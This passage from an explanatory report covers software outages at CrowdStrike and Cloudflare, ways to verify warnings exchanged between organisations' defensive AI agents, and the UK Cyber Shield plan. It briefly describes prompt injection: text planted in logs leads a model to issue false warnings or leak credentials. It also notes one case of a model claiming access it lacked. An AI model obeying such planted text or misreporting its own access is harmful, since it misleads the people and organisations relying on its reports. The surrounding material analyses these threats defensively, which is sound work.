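| Staged release | For sensor versions only | For software only |
| Automatic rollback | None on the crashed computers | None; engineers restored an old file by hand |

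The easiest fix for CrowdStrike was a bounds check, a line of code that compares the field number with the length of the list before reading from it. The sensor could then have skipped the faulty rule. An engineer could also prove that the sensor never reads past the end of the list, as with the parser's 64-byte buffer.

A safe default would have been the most useful check for Cloudflare. If the software had rejected the oversized file and kept the last good one, the model would have used slightly old features and visitors would probably have noticed nothing. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's recovery plan, identifies a second default that would have helped. When the bot detector failed, the rest of the system could have let requests through with an acceptable placeholder score.

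Releasing the updates in stages would have limited both outages, even if nobody had foreseen the particular faults. If CrowdStrike had first sent its rules to 0.1% of the computers that crashed, and had noticed the crashes before continuing, about 8,500 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

Rollback has the same advantage, since restoring the previous file doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the new one. At Cloudflare, it could have saved much of the time engineers spent looking for an attacker. But in the CrowdStrike outage, a central server couldn't reliably repair a computer that kept crashing, so the rollback had to happen on each computer before the sensor read the bad file again.

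### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis lists six findings, with dates for most of the fixes:

- From 27 July 2024, the tool that builds the sensor checked that the number of values matched the definition. It found no other rule type with the same fault.
- On 25 July, engineers added the bounds check to the program that reads the rules. They planned to extend it to older sensor versions by 9 August.
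- The validator would accept only a wildcard in field 21, and a broader check was due by 19 August.
- Tests now had to put a specific pattern in every field, and every new rule had to go through them.
- New rules would go to a small "canary" group first, then to successively larger groups, with a pause after each to look for crashes or a jump in false positives.
- Customers gained control over when and where they received this content.

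CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. It later addressed the restart loop with a self-recovery feature, which the company's *One Year Later* describes. The feature detects repeated crashes and moves the computer into safe mode, in which Windows starts with only its basic components.

CrowdStrike says the July failure can't recur. That is credible, because several of the fixes would each have stopped it. It is harder to judge how well the staged releases and self-recovery would handle a different fault, since most of the public information about them comes from the company. Customers may not have changed much. Sands, a specialist interviewed by Euronews (2025), expected that many had forgotten the disruption and done "little or nothing".

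### Two more outages during Cloudflare's repairs

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, 17 days after the first and before it had finished its fixes. Its engineers were rushing to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, by gradually increasing how much of each request the firewall could inspect. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off through a separate system that reached every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

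That system included a kill switch for disabling faulty rules quickly. Engineers had used it before, but never on this type of rule. On the older software, the switch made the program skip the rule as intended, but the program then tried to read the rule's missing results and returned an error. The failure affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. The bug had gone undetected for years in code that this safeguard depended on.

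The third outage came from the repair programme itself. In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic (2026) describe an attempt to automate the removal of internet addresses that customers bring to Cloudflare and then want to withdraw. The new software was supposed to request a list of addresses awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank, so the server returned every customer's addresses and the software began deleting them all.

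The program worked through the list gradually, and by the time an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks (25%). The gradual pace protected the rest, but Cloudflare hadn't designed the process as a staged release with a health check after each step. Recovery took until 23:03, more than four hours after the engineer intervened, because the program had also deleted settings that some customers needed. Cloudflare was building a system to restore saved copies of this data, but it wasn't yet in use.

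On 1 May 2026 Cloudflare announced that the programme was complete. A new tool, Snapstone, packages configuration changes, releases them in stages while monitoring the network's health, and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Software that can't read a new file now keeps using the old one where possible. Cloudflare's own security products had slowed its staff down during the outages, so the company created backup ways to reach 18 important services in an emergency. More than 200 people practised using these in April. A new rule bans the coding shortcut behind the November crash, and AI reviewers check new code against it.

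Cloudflare says that the November file would now fail at an early stage and affect only a small percentage of traffic. There has been little independent evidence since then. International Business Times Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (September 2026) cited a tracking service that counted 76 outages in 30 days across 49 components, though such counts include very small faults and Cloudflare denied any significant disruption. Outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026) reports that a partial outage on 26 November affected the dashboard customers use to change their settings, but not cached files or the security features at the edge of the network. This is consistent with better containment, but it doesn't show whether Snapstone would catch another bad feature file.

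### The cost of waiting

Staged release delays protective updates as well as faulty ones. If a vendor sends an update to three test groups and waits 15 minutes after each, most customers receive it 45 minutes late. According to CrowdStrike, an intruder takes less time than that, 29 minutes on average, to reach a second machine. Cloudflare produces a new feature file every five minutes, so with the same delay each file would be out of date before it reached everyone.

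The delay would have done little harm in July 2024, because CrowdStrike's new rules were meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques and the company released them as part of regular operations. Cloudflare also concluded that near-instant changes were useful in many cases but rarely necessary. A vendor could reserve a faster route for responding to attacks already under way, though Cloudflare's December outage occurred during this kind of urgent work.

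Staged releases also help only if somebody can see the failure. A crash is obvious, but the zero scores on Cloudflare's older software produced no error pages, so that release would have continued if the monitoring had counted only errors. A rule that missed one kind of attack would be even harder to notice during a 15-minute pause.

It is hard to choose a safe default for security software. If a bot detector lets traffic through when it fails, an attacker who learns how to crash it can switch off the protection. The alternative is to block everyone. Cloudflare's Access product did this in November 2025, keeping out both intruders and employees trying to log in to their companies' applications. When Cloudflare can't use the last good configuration, it now decides for each product whether to let traffic through or block it.

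### The NSA outage of November 2026

Urgent patches involve the same choice between speed and caution. On 17 November 2026 an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communications went offline. The agency said it happened during "scheduled routine maintenance", according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

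Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was more specific. He told Fox News that organisations were patching PHP flaws announced the month before, and that some systems, including some at the NSA, had not come back up as expected afterwards. Researchers had used AI to help find the flaws, so it contributed to the need for the patch, but neither statement suggests that AI wrote the patch or decided when to install it. The statements also don't show whether the patch was faulty or something went wrong when the systems restarted.

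Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages in the same week, and some lawmakers blamed the rush to fix flaws found by AI. Officials have not confirmed that this explains all the outages. Starks (2026) reports in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* that administration witnesses at a House hearing on 18 November repeatedly cited patching but didn't say that AI had found the flaws. Clayton testified that the outages were unrelated, and the witnesses said there was no evidence of a cyberattack. Microsoft said that its outage had nothing to do with AI.

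## Proving which agent and which model sent a warning

The faulty files from CrowdStrike and Cloudflare spread so far because every machine accepted what its own vendor sent. If organisations connect their defensive agents, as the UK plans to do, each agent will also receive warnings from other organisations' agents.

Suppose a hospital's agent receives a message from a power company's agent. According to the message, the address 203.0.113.45 is hostile and the hospital should block it. The hospital's agent could do so within seconds. But if the address belongs to the laboratory that sends the hospital its blood test results, a forged or mistaken warning would cut off those results without anyone breaking into the hospital. Before acting, the hospital would want to know:

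- who sent the message
- on whose authority the sender acted
- which model produced the warning
- whether anyone altered the message or the model
- whether the address really is hostile

### Signed messages and agent credentials

The standard proof of who sent a message is a digital signature. The sender signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describe how existing standards could do this for agents. In the hospital's case, the steps would be:

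1. The power company gives its agent a unique identifier within the company's own domain.
2. A credential service checks the agent's software and surroundings. It then issues a short-lived credential that links the identifier to the agent's public key.
3. The agent signs the warning together with the name of the recipient, an expiry time and a unique number.
4. The hospital checks the credential, the signature, the recipient and the expiry time, and rejects any number it has seen before.

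Without the expiry time and the unique number, an intruder could record a genuine warning and send it again months later, when the address might belong to a harmless business.

Signing and checking take well under a millisecond. The hospital has to trust the power company's credential service and already have its genuine public key. The agent's private key also has to stay secret, so the draft bars the language model from seeing any credentials, in case someone uses prompt injection to extract them. An attacker who plants text in the power company's logs might still cause the model to issue a false warning, and the software around the model would give it a valid signature.

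The same trick could work on the hospital's own model. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the source of an instruction given to an agent is hard to assess. It would be safer for an ordinary program at the hospital to check the signature and pass on only the address, the expiry time and a reason code, with no free text.

Many organisations don't yet give their agents identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, and that 45.6% have them use shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for programs. NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that an API key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it.

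A signature also doesn't show that the agent had permission to send the warning. To show this, the power company can issue a second credential stating that the agent acts for its security team and may send warnings to other organisations. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the permissions should narrow at each step. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a chain of several such steps, so the hospital would have trouble checking the authority behind a warning from a contractor's agent working for the power company's agent. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority each time it acts, using the organisation's own current record of who may do what. Even a perfect record would cover only what the power company can authorise, such as sending the hospital a warning. A change to the hospital's firewall would still need the hospital's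 authorisation.

Official guidance is at an early stage, particularly for messages between organisations. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a possible NIST project and lists security agents among its use cases, but leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. The paper drew more than 600 responses, and the demonstration was still only planned in November 2026, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). An IETF working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version.

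### Hardware attestation

A valid signature could come from an agent whose software an intruder has replaced. Attestation gives the hospital evidence of what was running:

1. As the power company's server starts, its hardware computes a hash of each piece of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
2. The hospital sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
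3. The hardware signs the hashes and the random number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The hospital checks that signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

Recent server processors and graphics processors can also run software in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area designed to keep even the server's owner from reading or changing what is inside. The processor's report on what is running there identifies the model only if the software also hashes the model's weights as it loads them. The power company's credential service could require such a report before issuing a credential. The hospital would then not have to check the report itself, but it would have to trust that the service had done so.

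Attestation adds little overhead and works for large models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on an Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, where protected execution reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one.

The hospital has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attack. Researchers have found weaknesses in all of these areas. Some attacks exploit firmware bugs, and others infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Manufacturers usually respond with updates, and because a report can include the firmware version, the hospital can refuse machines that lack them. Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory to recover keys used to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a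 key can produce a valid report for software that never ran on protected hardware. Intel and AMD replied that their protected hardware is not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

That reply is reasonable if the hospital worries about a remote intruder at the power company, but much less reassuring if the hospital distrusts whoever houses the server.

Attestation can also succeed while the software misbehaves. Attestation of only the code in CrowdStrike's sensor would still have succeeded with the faulty rules in place, because those rules were data. Similarly, an agent misled by a planted log entry is still running exactly the software described in its attestation report.

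### Rerunning the model

The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, could instead run the same model on the same input and compare the results. It would need the model's weights, the complete input, the settings and the seed (the number that determines the model's random choices). The check takes no longer than another run of the model, and often less time, because a computer can process a finished reply faster than it can generate one. Nobody has to trust the power company or a chip manufacturer, but whoever reruns the model has to be honest.

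Rounding can make two honest runs disagree, because its effect depends on the order of the calculations. For example, if each result is rounded to three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of other requests it is handling.

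These differences are usually tiny. But a model writes one token at a time, and if "hostile" and "harmless" have almost equal scores, rounding can determine which one it writes. Each later token then depends on that choice. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times, produced 80 different outputs.

One solution is to tolerate small differences. The *DiFR* method reruns the model with the same seed and measures how far each token departs from the expected one. Within about 300 tokens, it can detect a substitute with 4-bit weights, which are a common way to save money. A warning about one address could be much shorter, so the hospital might need the model's full written investigation or several warnings to detect the substitution.

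The alternative is to remove the differences. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that settles disputes by comparing reruns. Even one differing bit would make an honest disagreement look like cheating, so the service fixes the hardware and software to make every run identical. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a less restrictive method. The operator reports the hardware, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. A checker can then reproduce the output exactly, even for runs on several generations of Nvidia processors, so the check either passes or fails.

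Lack of access is probably a bigger obstacle for the hospital than rounding. The input includes the power company's logs, and if the company rents a closed model, neither organisation has the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here the statement is that a particular set of weights produced a particular output from a particular input, and the secret is the weights.

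The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the weights that the owner can't later match to different weights. The owner then runs the model and translates the whole computation into equations that hold only if every step was correct. A prover program shows that the equations hold by answering random challenges. Checking the answers takes much less computation than rerunning the model.

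A classic check on matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, shows why random challenges work. Suppose a prover claims that AB = C, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and columns. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random column of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes 75 million multiplications. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and any entry of C is wrong, the chance that the two results still agree is at most 1/p, which is less than one in two billion for a prime just above two billion. Real systems use more elaborate versions of this idea so that the checker doesn't need the matrices. They also derive the challenges from a hash of the prover's earlier messages, which turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later.

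The hospital would have to trust the cryptography, the checking program and the claim that the published commitment belongs to the named model, but it would not have to trust the power company or its hardware.

The time needed to prove which model produced an output has fallen quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve, which it tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model (Constantin, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, 2026). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

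Two other systems appeared the same month. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves complete replies from models with about 30 billion parameters. Song's FlashProve-Next checks a random sample of the computation.

| System | Parameters in the model | Proving time, compared with running the model | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active per token | 72 to 94 times | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds | Yes |
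| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | About 103 times | 8 MB | 11 seconds | By design, though the formal argument is unfinished |

The proving times are not directly comparable because each developer measured against a different way of running the model. All three systems are far slower than attestation. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, which is longer than the hospital would take to block the address. The hospital could block the address first and check the proof afterwards, as long as it can reverse the block.

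Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens. That is enough for a warning and a few log entries but not for a long investigation. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says each proof covers only one token by default. That could be enough if the model's final answer is a single word such as "hostile". An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

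Sable can prove up to 16,384 tokens, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops. But each proof reveals a little about the computation, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

Both systems generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the proofs rely on exact equations, which fail if rounding varies between runs. This version can behave differently from the ordinary model. Sable's whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the ordinary one at 86.3% of positions, although the whole-number versions of two newer models scored less than two percentage points lower on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The power company would have to use the whole-number version for its real warnings,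 since a proof about a different version wouldn't apply to them.

Song's system avoids this by checking the ordinary version and allowing for rounding at each step. It saves work by checking only random pieces. If a fraction σ of the pieces is wrong and the system checks k of them, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

The chance that 20 checks all miss the problem is about one in a million if half the pieces are wrong, but 82% if only 1% are. Sampling therefore works well for catching a company that has swapped in a cheaper model, because the swap changes nearly everything. The greater threat to the hospital is an intruder who changes one word from "harmless" to "hostile", and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the system's guarantee.

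*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) shows that sampling can save time when secrecy matters less. Its method committed to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. But each of the method's proofs discloses some of the model's weights and internal values.

The proof systems also need verifying. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's main guarantees in the proof assistant Lean. But Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

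### Whether the address is hostile

The table shows what each technique would tell the hospital.

| What the hospital wants to know | Signature and credentials | Attestation | Rerunning the model | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent the message? | Yes | Only which hardware and software | No | No |
| On whose authority? | Yes, for one step of delegation | No | No | No |
| Which model produced it? | Only the sender's word | Yes, if the report covers the weights | Yes, with access to the weights and input | Yes, for the committed weights |
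| Did anyone alter the message after signing? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Did anyone alter the model? | No | Yes, by comparison with the expected hash | Yes, within the method's tolerance | Yes, by comparison with the commitment |
| Is the address hostile? | No | No | No | No |

The mistaken verdict on Rebecca Blake's logins could have passed all these checks. The right model, running on unaltered software, could have examined genuine logs, and an authorised agent could have signed the result. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore treats an agent's identity and its reliability as separate claims, each needing its own evidence.

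Verifying the sender's identity helps the hospital judge reliability indirectly, because it can then keep a record of the power company's warnings. By the rule of three, 300 warnings without a mistake would suggest an error rate below 1%. The record goes out of date if the company changes its model, though attestation or a proof could reveal the change. But a corrupted system can have a clean record, as Taddeo and colleagues argued. Somebody also still has to find out whether each past warning was right.

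For the warning about 203.0.113.45, the hospital needs evidence about the address. The power company could send the log entries behind its verdict, for example 400 failed logins in ten minutes, and the hospital could search its own logs for the same address. Similar attempts there would strongly support the warning, but finding none would prove little, because the attacker may not have reached the hospital yet, which is when a warning is most useful. A third organisation's agreement would help only if that organisation had itself seen the activity. If it and the power company had copied the address from the same threat list, they would share any mistake in it.

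The power company may be unable to send its logs because they can contain employees' names, customers' details and the layout of equipment that controls the electricity supply. The hospital has a similar problem replying with its own records, which may identify patients. Either could send only the entries about one address, but the entries left out might include the innocent explanation, such as a security test that the power company had ordered.

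A zero-knowledge proof could in principle keep both the logs and the model's weights secret. The hospital would then learn only that some set of logs leads this model to classify the address as hostile, and an intruder could fabricate such logs. If each sensor signed its records as it made them, an intruder couldn't fabricate them later, but could still send misleading traffic for the sensors to record.

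An analyst at the power company who can see the logs could confirm the warning by phone without sending the logs. Meanwhile, the hospital could check that the laboratory doesn't use the address and then block it for an hour.

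## The United Kingdom's Cyber Shield and the case for verifying before connecting

The UK government plans to build the kind of network that the imaginary hospital and power company would belong to. Its Cyber Shield programme would connect AI agents that defend government, energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) leads the work. One of its senior officials argues that organisations can't yet rely on defensive agents, and wants researchers to prove which actions are safe to automate.

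### A five-year programme

The security minister, Dan Jarvis, outlined the idea in April 2026. In May, Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, announced a blueprint for a system that would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, published a fuller plan in July.

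The plan pairs red agents, which probe an organisation's systems for weaknesses, with blue agents, which defend those systems in real time. The names come from the teams in security exercises. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that each organisation would keep control of the agents on its own systems. The table shows the progress on each of the six functions that the NCSC wants, as listed in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*.

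| Planned function | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents reliable and explainable enough to make significant changes in real time | An unsolved research problem |
| Infrastructure that lets different organisations' agents trust one another | Draft standards for agent identity |
| Automated discovery and repair of vulnerabilities | Pilots have found flaws and helped to fix them, but fully autonomous repair doesn't exist |
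| Sharing of findings across organisations, so that agents can act on them | An NCSC service already alerts organisations to suspected compromises |
| Automated scanning of important UK networks | Exists in some form |
| Automated national responses, such as blocking malicious domains | Planned |

The government has made the most progress in finding flaws. By October, two pilots had used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Under the plan described in Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, agents would also start by identifying vulnerabilities and threats, and only later progress towards automated repair. The NCSC calls its approach "test, iterate, scale" and would start with defenders in government and critical sectors before moving to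 commercial products.

In July the NCSC gave no timeline. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs noted in SecurityBrief UK that it had also announced no budget, and predicted that defenders waiting for something to deploy would keep waiting. By November, techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* described a five-year programme in which the NCSC supplies the core platform and the data while companies build the defensive tools. techUK, which represents technology companies, was still asking how its members could take part. The government partner is also unclear, because techUK names the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, while the July reports named the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

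### Why attackers can use AI more freely

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in September why the harder functions will take time. His blog post, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake, that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the argument that follows, which runs roughly like this:

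1. Attackers get a clear signal of success. An exploit works or fails, and malware either contacts its operator or stays silent. Automated tools handle such signals well.
2. Defenders often get no such signal.
3. Defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A failed attack may cost the attacker nothing, but a bad patch can take down a company's VPN and a bad firewall rule can stop part of its business.
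4. Because mistakes are so costly and success is so hard to measure, a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.
5. Defenders therefore can't use AI in the way attackers can, and AI-enabled attacks will probably grow faster than automated defence.

Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between a successful attack and a defensive mistake that brings down the company's IT, except that with the mistake they would have someone to phone and blame.

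The contrast in the first two steps has exceptions. Attackers can get false signals too, such as when they break into a decoy, and Claude claimed access it didn't have in the espionage campaign described earlier. But attackers can tolerate such errors. In *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, the security blogger bulutmf observes that an attacker can ask a model for twenty versions of a deceptive message and use only the best one. A defender who isolates twenty servers to find the infected one causes nineteen unnecessary outages.

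Defenders also have some tasks with fairly good oracles, such as repairing a program whose flaw causes a crash. Chismon accepts this. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he treats penetration testing and searching for vulnerabilities as offensive techniques that defenders can use safely, because they test applications before release and report the flaws to developers. His argument is about changes to running systems.

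The fourth step is the weakest. It infers that someone must weigh each action because someone must answer for it, but those are different requirements. Nobody at QNET weighed whether to isolate the laptop, but the company could still hold a manager responsible for letting Defender isolate laptops. A person can answer for a policy if they understood beforehand what actions it allowed and how much harm those could do. Chismon's practical advice is closer to this than to his fourth step, since he wants organisations to identify the lowest-risk actions and automate those first.

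### Five ways to judge an action

The NCSC's framework rates the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The next table applies these factors to four actions. In the table, reach means how many systems the action touches, impact means how much it changes them, and criticality means how much depends on them.

| Action | Reach | Impact | Criticality | Predictability | Reversibility |
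|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a threat report for an analyst | One reader | Indirect | Low | Moderate, since the summary may contain errors | The analyst can ignore it |
| Block one outside address for an hour | One organisation | Some connections fail | Depends on who uses the address | High, if a checker has tested the rule | Lapses by itself |
| Isolate a hospital server | One machine and everything that relies on it | Severe | High | Depends on the map of dependencies | The connection returns, but a delayed treatment may have done harm |
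| Block a domain across the country | Every connected organisation | Anything from nothing to the loss of a major service | Unknown until someone checks who uses the domain | Low without that check | Quick, if every organisation receives the correction |

Chismon recommends starting with tasks like the first, where AI advises a person and changes nothing itself.

Reach and reversibility are the easiest to verify. An engineer can count the machines that a command would affect and test whether a block expires. Verifying impact and criticality requires an accurate record of which systems depend on which others. Predictability is hardest to verify for a language model, which can respond differently to the same alert, but a checker between the agent and its tools can limit the agent's actions. The organisation then needs to predict only the effects of the permitted actions.

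### What Chismon wants researchers to prove

The NCSC promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence, and in October it added an AI chapter to its research problem book. In September, Chismon had already named the main assurance problem, which is how to prove "deterministically" that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. ITPro reports two examples. The first is whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect. The second is whether it could take a system apart and show exactly which network calls the system could ever make.

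Logs alone can't settle the first question, because they show only the routes that clients used, and others may exist. An engineer can use a tool like Batfish to compute every route that the network permits. If clients used 40 routes last year and the configuration permits 4,000, the needed routes probably include most of the 40 and a few of the other 3,960. No calculation can identify those few, because they depend on people's plans. But AI could help staff trace who set up each unused route and why, and the organisation could then close the ones that nobody claims.

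The second question has a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, implies that no procedure can determine what every possible program will do when it runs, including which network calls it will make. A tool can instead produce a list that is certain to include every call the program could make, but may also include some it never would. A firewall that permits everything on the list and blocks the rest can't break the program's communications, though it may leave an unnecessary route for an intruder.

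The list is more useful for some programs than for others. If a program always contacts the same update server, the list has one entry. If it instead reads the server's address from a settings file that anyone in the office can edit, a complete list has to include every address on the internet. The tool would then need to analyse the settings file as well and prove who can change it.

Neither example requires verifying the AI, because the AI would search for a proof about the network or the program, and a simpler checker could then test that proof, as a proof assistant's kernel does. Chismon expects such results to give organisations the confidence to automate some defensive actions. Organisations could also use the results to remove unneeded connections before an attack, without having to decide whether anything is malicious.

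### Building better oracles

In *Winning the AI Cyber Race*, Epp reaches a similar diagnosis by considering how AI is trained. He borrows a rule of thumb from Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, that the easier it is to verify the result of a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Sudoku, for example, is hard to solve but easy to check. An attacker's program can tell whether it has gained control of a machine by checking which user it is running as. Most of a defender's alerts are false, for the base-rate reasons given earlier, so a model trained on them learns from bad labels.

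Epp compares two AI systems to show how much verification helps. Google's Sec-Gemini, which reconstructs an attack from log entries, had a precision of about 12%. Microsoft's Project Ire, which judges whether Windows drivers are malicious, had a precision of 98% and found 83% of the malicious ones. Project Ire uses conventional tools to run and take apart each file, and a second agent checks each claim against the tools' output. Epp attributes the difference to these checks, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the systems do different tasks and reconstructing an attack from logs may be harder than classifying one file.

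Epp proposes that defenders build more tasks with clear answers. Several of his examples resemble checks already described: attestation, rules such as "this storage must not be public", and replaying recorded attacks to test a detector. He also recommends canaries, which are decoys such as a fake password that no employee has any reason to use. Harmless events hardly ever trigger a canary, so an alert is very likely to be real, which largely avoids the base-rate problem. A backup program may still trigger one by opening a decoy file, and a canary cannot detect an intruder who never touches it.

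A reader named Matthias replied that many attackers break no rule that a verifier could check, because they log in with a valid password and use approved tools. He also warned that people may stop questioning a conclusion once a system has "verified" it, and that attackers will then study the verifier. He argued that where nobody can verify the intention behind an action, organisations should limit the damage a wrong judgement can do.

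This reply returns to Chismon's third step, which Epp mostly leaves out. A better oracle might establish that a hospital server is infected, but not that disconnecting it while doctors are using it is the right response.

### What connection adds

Connecting defences changes the risk even if each agent stays exactly as reliable as before. Suppose 100 organisations each run an agent with a 1% chance of making a wrong block on any given day. If the errors are independent, there is an average of

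100 × 0.01 = 1

error a day. Five or more organisations would make a mistake on the same day only about once a year, and the chance of all 100 doing so is 0.01¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose that all the errors have one shared cause, such as a threat list that every agent uses, and that the list contains a serious mistake on 1% of days. The average is still one error a day, but all 100 organisations fail together on three or four days a year and there are no errors on the other days. The last column of the table shows a mixed case, in which a tenth of each agent's errors come from the shared cause.

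| | Independent errors | One shared cause | A tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no errors | 37% | 99% | 40% |
| Days when all 100 fail | Practically none | 1% | 0.1%, or about one day in three years |

Errors do more damage when they happen all at once than when they are spread out. If a national team can restore ten organisations a day, it can fix each scattered error within a day, so 100 errors cause about 100 days of disruption in total. If all 100 happen at once, the first ten organisations wait one day and the last ten wait ten days, for a total of 550 days. A hospital that fails alone can also send patients to a neighbouring hospital, but not if that hospital has the same fault.

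No single organisation could detect a shared cause from its own records, because its agent makes a wrong block on 1% of days whether or not the errors share a cause. This matters for a programme that plans to test before scaling. Suppose five organisations run the agents for 100 days without a mistake. If errors are independent, this counts as 500 trials, and by the rule of three the daily error rate is probably below 0.6%. If errors have one shared cause, it counts as only 100 trials, and the limit rises to 3%. At a true rate of 1%, the pilot would still have no errors 37% of the time with a shared cause, but less than 1% of the time with independent errors.

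Cyber Shield's tools will share potential causes of failure by design, because the NCSC is to supply the platform and data. The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages each had a shared cause of this kind. Having many companies build the tools should make their errors more varied, but perhaps not by much. In the AIDA experiment, two very different language models made four of their five errors on the same alerts.

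#### False warnings that spread

Connected agents can also pass errors to one another. If each organisation that accepts a false warning forwards it to ten others, and each of those accepts it with a probability of 5%, an average of 0.5 organisations accept it at each step for every one that accepted it before. The warning then dies out after reaching about

1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

organisations on average. If the acceptance rate rises to 20%, the number doubles at each step, and a warning that survives the first few steps can reach most of the network.

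Agents may become more likely to accept the warning as it spreads if they mistake repeated copies for independent evidence. They could avoid this by forwarding the original signed message and counting the organisations that observed the attack rather than those that forwarded the warning. Even then, an attacker who deceived one trusted observer could cut off an address from all 100 organisations.

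#### Responses that trigger other responses

Suppose a power company's agent isolates a server that also sends readings to a water company. The water company's agent interprets the missing readings as sabotage and closes its own connection. The power company's agent then records the lost connection as further evidence of an attack. Both agents have followed their rules, and testing either one alone would not reveal an error.

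Red agents could cause something similar. If an organisation's red agent probes a system the organisation shares with a supplier, the supplier's blue agent may report the probe to everyone else as an attack. The organisation could tell the supplier about the test in advance, but then the test would no longer show how the supplier responds to a surprise.

Properties that hold in each organisation may also fail when organisations are combined. For example, two hospitals might cover for each other, with each hospital's agent allowed to disconnect its own admissions system only if the other hospital's is connected. If both agents check at 09:00:00 and find the other system connected, they can both disconnect at 09:00:01. A shared program that permits one disconnection at a time would prevent this, and engineers could prove that it does. But they would have to specify the property for the pair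 of hospitals and check it before connecting them, because neither hospital's own proof covers it.

### Limits and rollback instead of proof

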